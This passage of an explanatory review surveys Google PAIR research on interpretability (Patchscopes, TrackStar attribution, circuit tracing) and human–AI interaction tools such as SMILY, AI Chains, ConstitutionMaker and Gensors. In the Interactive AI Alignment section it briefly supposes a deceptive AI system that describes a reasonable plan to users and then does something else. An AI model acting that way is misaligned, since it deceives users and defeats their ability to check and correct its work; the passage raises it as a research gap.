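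The problem remains when researchers use a model to interpret its own vectors. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt about purple broccoli, inserted the vector for "broccoli" into a second prompt and asked whether the object was green or purple. The models answered "green". Across four models, strong associations like the one between broccoli and green reduced the faithfulness of the answers by 18.84% on average. To correct for this, Gong and colleagues ask again with the plain word "broccoli" in place of the vector, which reveals the model's default preference, and subtract part of that preference from the first result. This gave a relative improvement in performance of up to 33%.

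Another weakness is that the reading model was never trained for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an inserted vector can push it outside its normal range. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models on about a million example questions about vectors. They tested these models on made-up personal facts that only the model under study had learned. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without this training to 14%, and reached 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. So some knowledge does pass through the vectors, but most answers were still wrong, and the trained models gave them without any sign of doubt.

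By September 2026, Patchscopes was far behind newer methods at recovering the content of a passage. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had each method answer questions about short texts using only a single vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.027 out of 1, earlier trained readers scored between 0.42 and 0.49, and Zhao and colleagues' own method scored 0.61. Their method reconstructs the passage and then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction, so a person can see where an error came in. It still invents some details. The test measures how well a method recovers text the researcher already has, not how well it finds the hidden knowledge that Li and colleagues were looking for.

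Patchscopes is best for suggesting what a vector might contain, which another method can then check. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) generates candidate descriptions, then checks them by scoring each one against the original vector.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Bolukbasi has also worked on training data attribution, which estimates which training examples most influenced a given output. The direct method would be to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but training a large model even once takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which Bolukbasi co-wrote, introduced TrackStar, a method that estimates influence with less computation.

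TrackStar compares the gradient of a training passage with the gradient of an answer. A text's gradient lists how sensitive the model's error on that text is to each of the model's weights, and so how training on the text would adjust them. If the passage and the answer have similar gradients, training on the passage should have made the answer more likely. TrackStar scales each gradient to length 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For an imaginary model with two weights, an answer with gradient (3, 4) and a passage with gradient (6, 8) get the maximum score of 1, because both gradients point the same way. A passage with gradient (4, −3) scores 0. Without the scaling, long, irrelevant passages often score highest because their gradients are large.

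The model in the study had 8 billion weights, so Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. They also reduced the effect of weights whose gradients are always large, and of adjustments common to all the test questions. This let them search the model's entire training set of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, for 5,415 facts. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Earlier studies of models with billions of weights had searched only a small part of the training data, for far fewer outputs.

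To test the results, Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The probability rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar's top ten passages and 0.83 for those from BM25, a standard keyword search. But BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

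A passage can influence a model's answer without stating the fact, because the model can reach the answer by association. When prompted about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa". The passage ranked most influential was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California, and may have strengthened a link between the name and Ethiopia. In another case, a passage saying that a writer was born in Amsterdam supported the answer that his native language was Dutch. A passage that does state the fact may have little effect if the model learned the fact early in training.

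Some results were noise, such as an advertisement for a gaming podcast that ranked as the top passage for Cadillac's origins in Detroit. One extra training step at the end is also only a rough substitute for removing a passage and retraining. But with larger models and longer training, the influential passages came closer to those that state the fact, so the method may become more useful for finding the source of a model's errors.

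### Later work by Pearce and Yuan

Attribution links an answer to the training data but reveals little about the steps in between. Circuit tracing, an Anthropic method to which Pearce was a core contributor in March 2025, is meant to map those steps. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the model. It was built from features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the strongest contributions as a graph. They then suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

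Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute copies the original imperfectly and may produce the same output through different steps. The method also takes the attention heads' behaviour as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one word and not another. Each graph covers only one prompt. Because researchers label features partly by reading the texts that activate them most, the 2021 advice to check several datasets still applies.

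Yuan's recent work returns to whether a model uses what it encodes, a question the BERT classifiers left open. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) lists Yuan as a co-author at Google DeepMind. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models a long list of words that traced a random walk from square to square. The researchers never showed the models the grid, but the models' hidden representations came to reflect it, with similar vectors for words on neighbouring squares.

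The models could use this structure to continue the walk immediately. They struggled when the walk was in a user's message and the answer had to come a few tokens later, although the grid was just as clear in their vectors. In a harder test, Lepori and colleagues added examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked for the result from a new square. Open models reached about 40% accuracy at best on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. A classifier like those of 2019 would have detected the grid without showing that the models had trouble using it.

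GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids. The Gemini models got nearly everything right when given the coordinates explicitly. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, which may no longer have this weakness.

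## What did they learn about people working with AI?

In the essay *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2017), Josh Lovejoy and Jess Holbrook argued that machine learning won't identify which problem a team should solve. Before building a model, the team has to find a real need by studying people, and then ask whether machine learning meets it better than simpler software would. Lovejoy and Holbrook also advised teams to test an idea by having a person play the part of the system, and to decide early whether false alarms or misses would hurt users more.

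The *People + AI Guidebook*, which PAIR released in 2019, turned this approach into advice for product teams. Google's *Learn to prototype Responsible AI with the PAIR Guidebook and MakerSuite* recommends it to developers, designers, product managers and students. The Guidebook advises teams to help users trust a system only as much as it deserves. When a model's confidence is low, for example, a product can show several likely answers instead of one. A photo app might offer three possible cities for a picture, which prompts users to judge for themselves.

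### An image search for pathologists

Finding out whether people should trust a system is much harder than asking them how much they do. Cai, Reif and colleagues faced this difficulty with SMILY, a program that searches past cases for images resembling a patient's tissue sample (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019). Pathologists use such comparisons to judge, for instance, how severe a prostate cancer is, but two samples can look alike for reasons that don't matter to the diagnosis.

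SMILY represents each image as a vector of 128 numbers and returns the images with the nearest vectors. Three controls let the doctor say which kind of similarity matters:

- **Region:** The doctor crops the image to one gland, say, and SMILY searches with the crop.
- **Example:** The doctor picks good results, and SMILY searches with the average of their vectors.
- **Concept:** The doctor moves a slider to get more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

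To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images showed each feature. A linear classifier then found the direction in the vector space that separates images with the feature from those without it. If the original image has vector *q* and the direction is *v*, setting the slider to +0.5 makes SMILY search from *q* + 0.5*v*. This doesn't require retraining the underlying model, and 20 labelled images gave almost the same direction as the full set.

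Pathologists used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly the desired feature appeared, without knowing which results came from the controls. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 5.4 with the sliders, from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping and from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples.

In the main study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary ranked list of similar images. Other pathologists had previously disagreed about all six.

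| Average rating out of 7 | SMILY | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust in its benevolence | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 participants preferred SMILY. Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, and describe the benefits as coming "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy". But with only 72 diagnoses, the study could easily have missed a small loss or gain, and they acknowledge that detecting one would take a full clinical trial. Participants trusted SMILY more, but there was no evidence that their diagnoses improved, so it's unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

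The pathologists also used the controls to investigate surprising results, as well as to get better ones. When they wondered whether SMILY's algorithm was wrong or they had missed something, they could crop out the part they suspected of misleading it and search again. But a doctor can also keep adjusting the search until it supports the diagnosis they already had in mind. One participant worried about doing this, and Cai and colleagues list confirmation bias as a risk.

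### AI Chains

Cai and Terry next gave users this kind of control over language models. The models of the time often did one part of a complicated task and neglected the rest. Wu, Terry and Cai (2022), in *AI Chains*, proposed prompt chaining, which splits a task into several prompts so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. From 73 existing demonstrations of language models, they drew eight basic operations for building chains:

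| Operation | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Classification | Assigns the input to a category |
| Factual query | Supplies a fact |
| Generation | Writes something new, such as a two-sentence horror story |
| Ideation | Lists ideas or examples |
| Information extraction | Picks out details, such as the airports in a travel request |
| Rewriting | Changes the form of a text, for instance by translating it |
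| Split points | Breaks one text into a list |
| Compose points | Merges a list into one text |

Their main example is some blunt feedback on a talk by an imaginary presenter named Alex, which the user wants to make friendlier and more helpful. Alex's slides have too much text, the talk has no clear structure, and Alex doesn't engage the audience. With a single prompt, the model wrote a rather impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three problems. The chain has three steps:

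1. Split points turns the feedback into a list of three problems.
2. Ideation runs separately on each problem. For "too much text", it suggests using more graphics and bullet points.
3. Compose points combines the problems and suggestions into one friendly paragraph.

The interface shows the chain as a flow chart and puts the text passed between steps in editable boxes. A user who dislikes the bullet-point idea can delete it after step 2, so step 3 never receives it. Users can also reword the prompt for any step, or add, remove and reconnect steps.

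Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 people who were not machine learning specialists. Each did one task twice, once with a chain and once with a plain text box connected to the same model. Half rewrote Alex's feedback, and half made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Two judges who didn't know which method produced each result preferred the chained one 85% and 80% of the time. Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box, and transparency at 5.4 and 3.8.

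With the text box, 51% of participants' runs repeated the previous one in the hope of better output, compared with 36% with the chain. When they made edits, they refined the model's text 77% of the time with the chain and 41% with the text box, where they more often threw it away. The text box also made it easier to drift off task. One person liked a practice sentence, "That man is suspicious to me", so much that they tried to get the model to write a story about the man.

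The blind judging makes this better evidence than ratings alone. But the researchers had designed both chains in advance, and nine participants found chains more complex to use. In a follow-up study, *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four designers and developers built their own chains. All four succeeded, and their chains averaged 5.5 steps, though they had drafted their prompts beforehand. The study also describes how a change to one prompt can break the whole chain, for example by producing a numbered list where the next step needs a short phrase.

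Current models can handle Alex's feedback in one prompt, so chains probably no longer improve results on a task this simple. Users may still want to see and correct the intermediate steps, however good the model is.

### From PromptMaker to Google AI Studio

PAIR also studied how people write prompts. In *PromptMaker*, Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) built a tool that lets users write a prompt with a blank in it and test it on different inputs. They interviewed eight Google employees, most of them designers, who used it for several weeks to try out product ideas. They also held a workshop with three engineers who were already building features from prompts.

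Designers had previously needed an engineer to turn a sketch into a working prototype. Now they could test an idea themselves and show colleagues the result. One designer estimated that this was "maybe four times as fast", though nobody timed it.

Getting a prompt to work was often guesswork. "Use the word in a sentence" failed for one participant, while "The sentence that uses the word would be" succeeded, because the model was continuing text rather than following instructions. Developers have since largely solved that problem by training models to follow instructions. Another participant gave the model tourist descriptions of Seattle as examples and couldn't stop it from writing about Seattle. Participants also struggled to tell whether a change had helped, since the output varied from run to run. "I just kind of eyeball it," one said. Before LLM Comparator, developers at Google had the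 same trouble evaluating whole models.

Dixon and Terry wrote in 2023 that PAIR had contributed to MakerSuite, Google's tool for prototyping with language models, and that the tool built on the PromptMaker research. They said MakerSuite cut prototyping time "from months to minutes", a much bigger claim than the PromptMaker study supports. In May 2023, James and Tokumine announced in *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* that developers could use MakerSuite with PaLM 2, then Google's newest model.

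Google dropped the name MakerSuite in December, when it launched AI Studio, which ETCentric's *Google Debuts Turnkey Gemini AI Studio for Developing Apps* (2023) called essentially a revamped MakerSuite. Google was still adding to it in October 2025, when *Leveling up your developer experience in Google AI Studio* (Kilpatrick and Reshi, 2025) described a single workspace for Google's models. According to eWeek's *Google's Got a Brand New AI Studio*, it has grown from a "prompt playground" into a full environment for developing apps.

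Cai and colleagues later took prototypes out of the office with MobileMaker (2024), which lets people test an AI feature on a phone and change it by describing what they want. In a study, the 16 participants came across unexpected inputs and enjoyed making changes, but they may have held back complaints about problems the tool couldn't fix. Cai also co-wrote *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 characters run by a language model lived in a simulated town and spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party.

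### What writers got from Wordcraft

The engineers in the PromptMaker workshop were building a tool for creative writers, probably the story editor Wordcraft. Wordcraft hides its prompts behind buttons. When a writer selects a phrase and asks for more detail, the program inserts the story and the phrase into a ready-made prompt that begins with four short examples. In one example, a tree's shadow creeps up a sidewalk, and a request to describe the tree follows. Other buttons rewrite a passage, for instance to make it funnier, and writers can discuss the story with a chatbot.

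*Wordcraft* (2021) presented the editor as a prototype and promised formal user studies. For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), the team commissioned 13 professional writers to use the editor. The writers found it helpful for brainstorming, story details, invented worlds and background research. It was much worse at keeping to a writer's style and voice, and it understood little of what was happening in the story.

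These are the impressions of a few writers using LaMDA, a long-outdated Google model. Newer models follow a plot far better. The problem of voice may last longer, because an established writer has a particular style and audience, and a button made for everyone is not tailored to either.

### Alignment as an interaction problem

The pathologists and the writers had similar trouble getting the system to do what they meant. Researchers call the general problem alignment, and much of their work on it changes the model through training. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) considered what a user can do while working with an already trained model.

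In ordinary software, the user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word. With AI, the user describes a result and the system decides how to produce it. Terry and colleagues identify three things the two must therefore align on, and illustrate them with a request to "write a TODO app":

- **Specification alignment** is agreement on the goal. The assistant might first describe the app it intends to write, with its programming language and features, so that the user can correct it.
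- **Process alignment** is agreement on the method. The assistant might say which code libraries and style it will use.
- **Evaluation alignment** means helping the user check and understand the result. The assistant might run the app in a safe test environment and add comments to the code.

An image generator fails at specification alignment when it leaves out half of what the user asked for, even if the picture is beautiful. If it includes everything the user asked for but draws it poorly, that is a different kind of failure.

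Sometimes an AI's real process is too hard for a user to follow. Terry and colleagues suggest offering a "surrogate process", a simpler version that the user can control. In one spreadsheet tool, the model writes code and the program translates it into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the model writes new code from them.

The paper applies these ideas to existing products but doesn't test them in an experiment. It also leaves out deceptive AI, which matters because a deceptive system could describe a reasonable plan and then do something else. The paper is mainly useful as a checklist for designers. It has also influenced work on evaluation. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses the three kinds of alignment to argue that testing a model's answers isn't enough, because a model may answer correctly and still leave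 users unable to verify the answer.

### Turning complaints into rules

Telling an AI what you want is hard partly because people often know that they dislike an answer before they know why. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) built ConstitutionMaker, a tool that helps people turn such reactions into written rules, or principles, for a chatbot.

The chatbot gives three possible replies at each turn, and the user can praise, criticise or rewrite one of them. If the user praises or criticises a reply, a language model suggests three reasons, and the user picks one or writes their own. The model then turns the reason into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's prompt, where the user can edit it.

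One participant told a travel chatbot about a week's holiday in Japan and immediately got a seven-day itinerary. The participant complained that the chatbot had ignored the user's interests. The resulting principle was that whenever someone mentions a destination, the chatbot should ask about their interests before giving an itinerary. The principle is more useful than the complaint because it specifies what to do and when.

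Petridis and colleagues compared the tool with a version that gave one reply at a time and left users to write the principles themselves. Fourteen professionals at a large technology company spent 20 minutes with each, and 12 preferred the full tool. The participants wrote an average of 6.8 principles with the full tool and 4.4 with the other version. They rated how well their principles guided the chatbot at 5.8 out of 7 with the full tool and 4.0 with the other version. They also rated the full tool as less mentally demanding, at 3.0 compared with 5.2.

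Writing more principles doesn't necessarily mean writing better ones. Some principles were too specific or conflicted with each other, and the study didn't test whether other people preferred the resulting chatbots. It is also unclear how much the principles reflected the users' own views, since 45 of the 95 written with the full tool came from a reason the model had suggested. Participants usually accepted a suggested reason when giving praise (37 of 40 times) but usually wrote their own when giving criticism (20 of 28).

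### Measured and perceived benefit

Ratings like these can't show whether people work better with AI. To examine that question in *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (2024), Crystal Qian and Wexler gave 76 software engineers a programming exam, with and without access to Google's chatbot Bard, and compared how the engineers performed with how they thought they had done.

How much Bard helped depended on the engineer's experience, the type of question, and whether Qian and Wexler looked at measured results or the engineers' own reports. Novices did better with Bard on open-ended problems. But the engineers relied on the chatbot more as the exam went on, and some showed signs of complacency, accepting its answers without enough checking. The study had 76 participants, many more than the others here. Bard was an early chatbot, so any benefit would differ in size today, but the gap between measured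 and reported benefit is a reason for caution about tools tested only with questionnaires.

### Gensors

One of those tools, *Gensors* (Liu, Fiannaca, Cai and colleagues, 2025), lets people describe what a camera should watch for, such as a toddler getting into trouble. In an early trial with six designers, participants kept adding conditions to a single prompt until it became unwieldy and the model failed to apply some of them.

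Gensors breaks the request into separate questions, such as whether any objects might fall or any electrical outlets are uncovered. By default, a fast model answers all the questions every few seconds and a more capable one combines the answers into a verdict, which is effectively a chain. Users can test, edit or switch off each question on its own. They can also ask the program to suggest more questions, or to compare two sets of pictures and suggest what distinguishes them.

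Twelve technically skilled Google employees made one sensor with Gensors and one with an ordinary prompt. One sensor checked for a cluttered desk and the other for dangers to a toddler. Participants rated their control at 6.3 out of 7 with Gensors and 4.5 with the prompt, and their ability to express what they wanted at 6.4 and 4.2. They also rated their ability to test the sensor higher with Gensors, but the difference was not significant.

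The suggestions reminded many participants of hazards they had forgotten, such as uncovered outlets. One participant found them "too easy to say yes to", and ConstitutionMaker's suggested reasons could have the same problem. Some suggestions were wrong. For example, the model suggested checking that the toilet lid was closed in one participant's bedroom, which had no toilet.

The model's verdict sometimes switched between "cluttered" and "uncluttered" when nothing on the desk had changed. Three participants took this as a sign that the model was unsure and that they should refine their instructions. That was a sensible way to judge how far to trust it, but it doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5, which Google has since replaced with much better models. They also didn't measure how often the finished sensors were right, which, for a sensor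 that monitors a toddler, matters more than how much control the parent feels.
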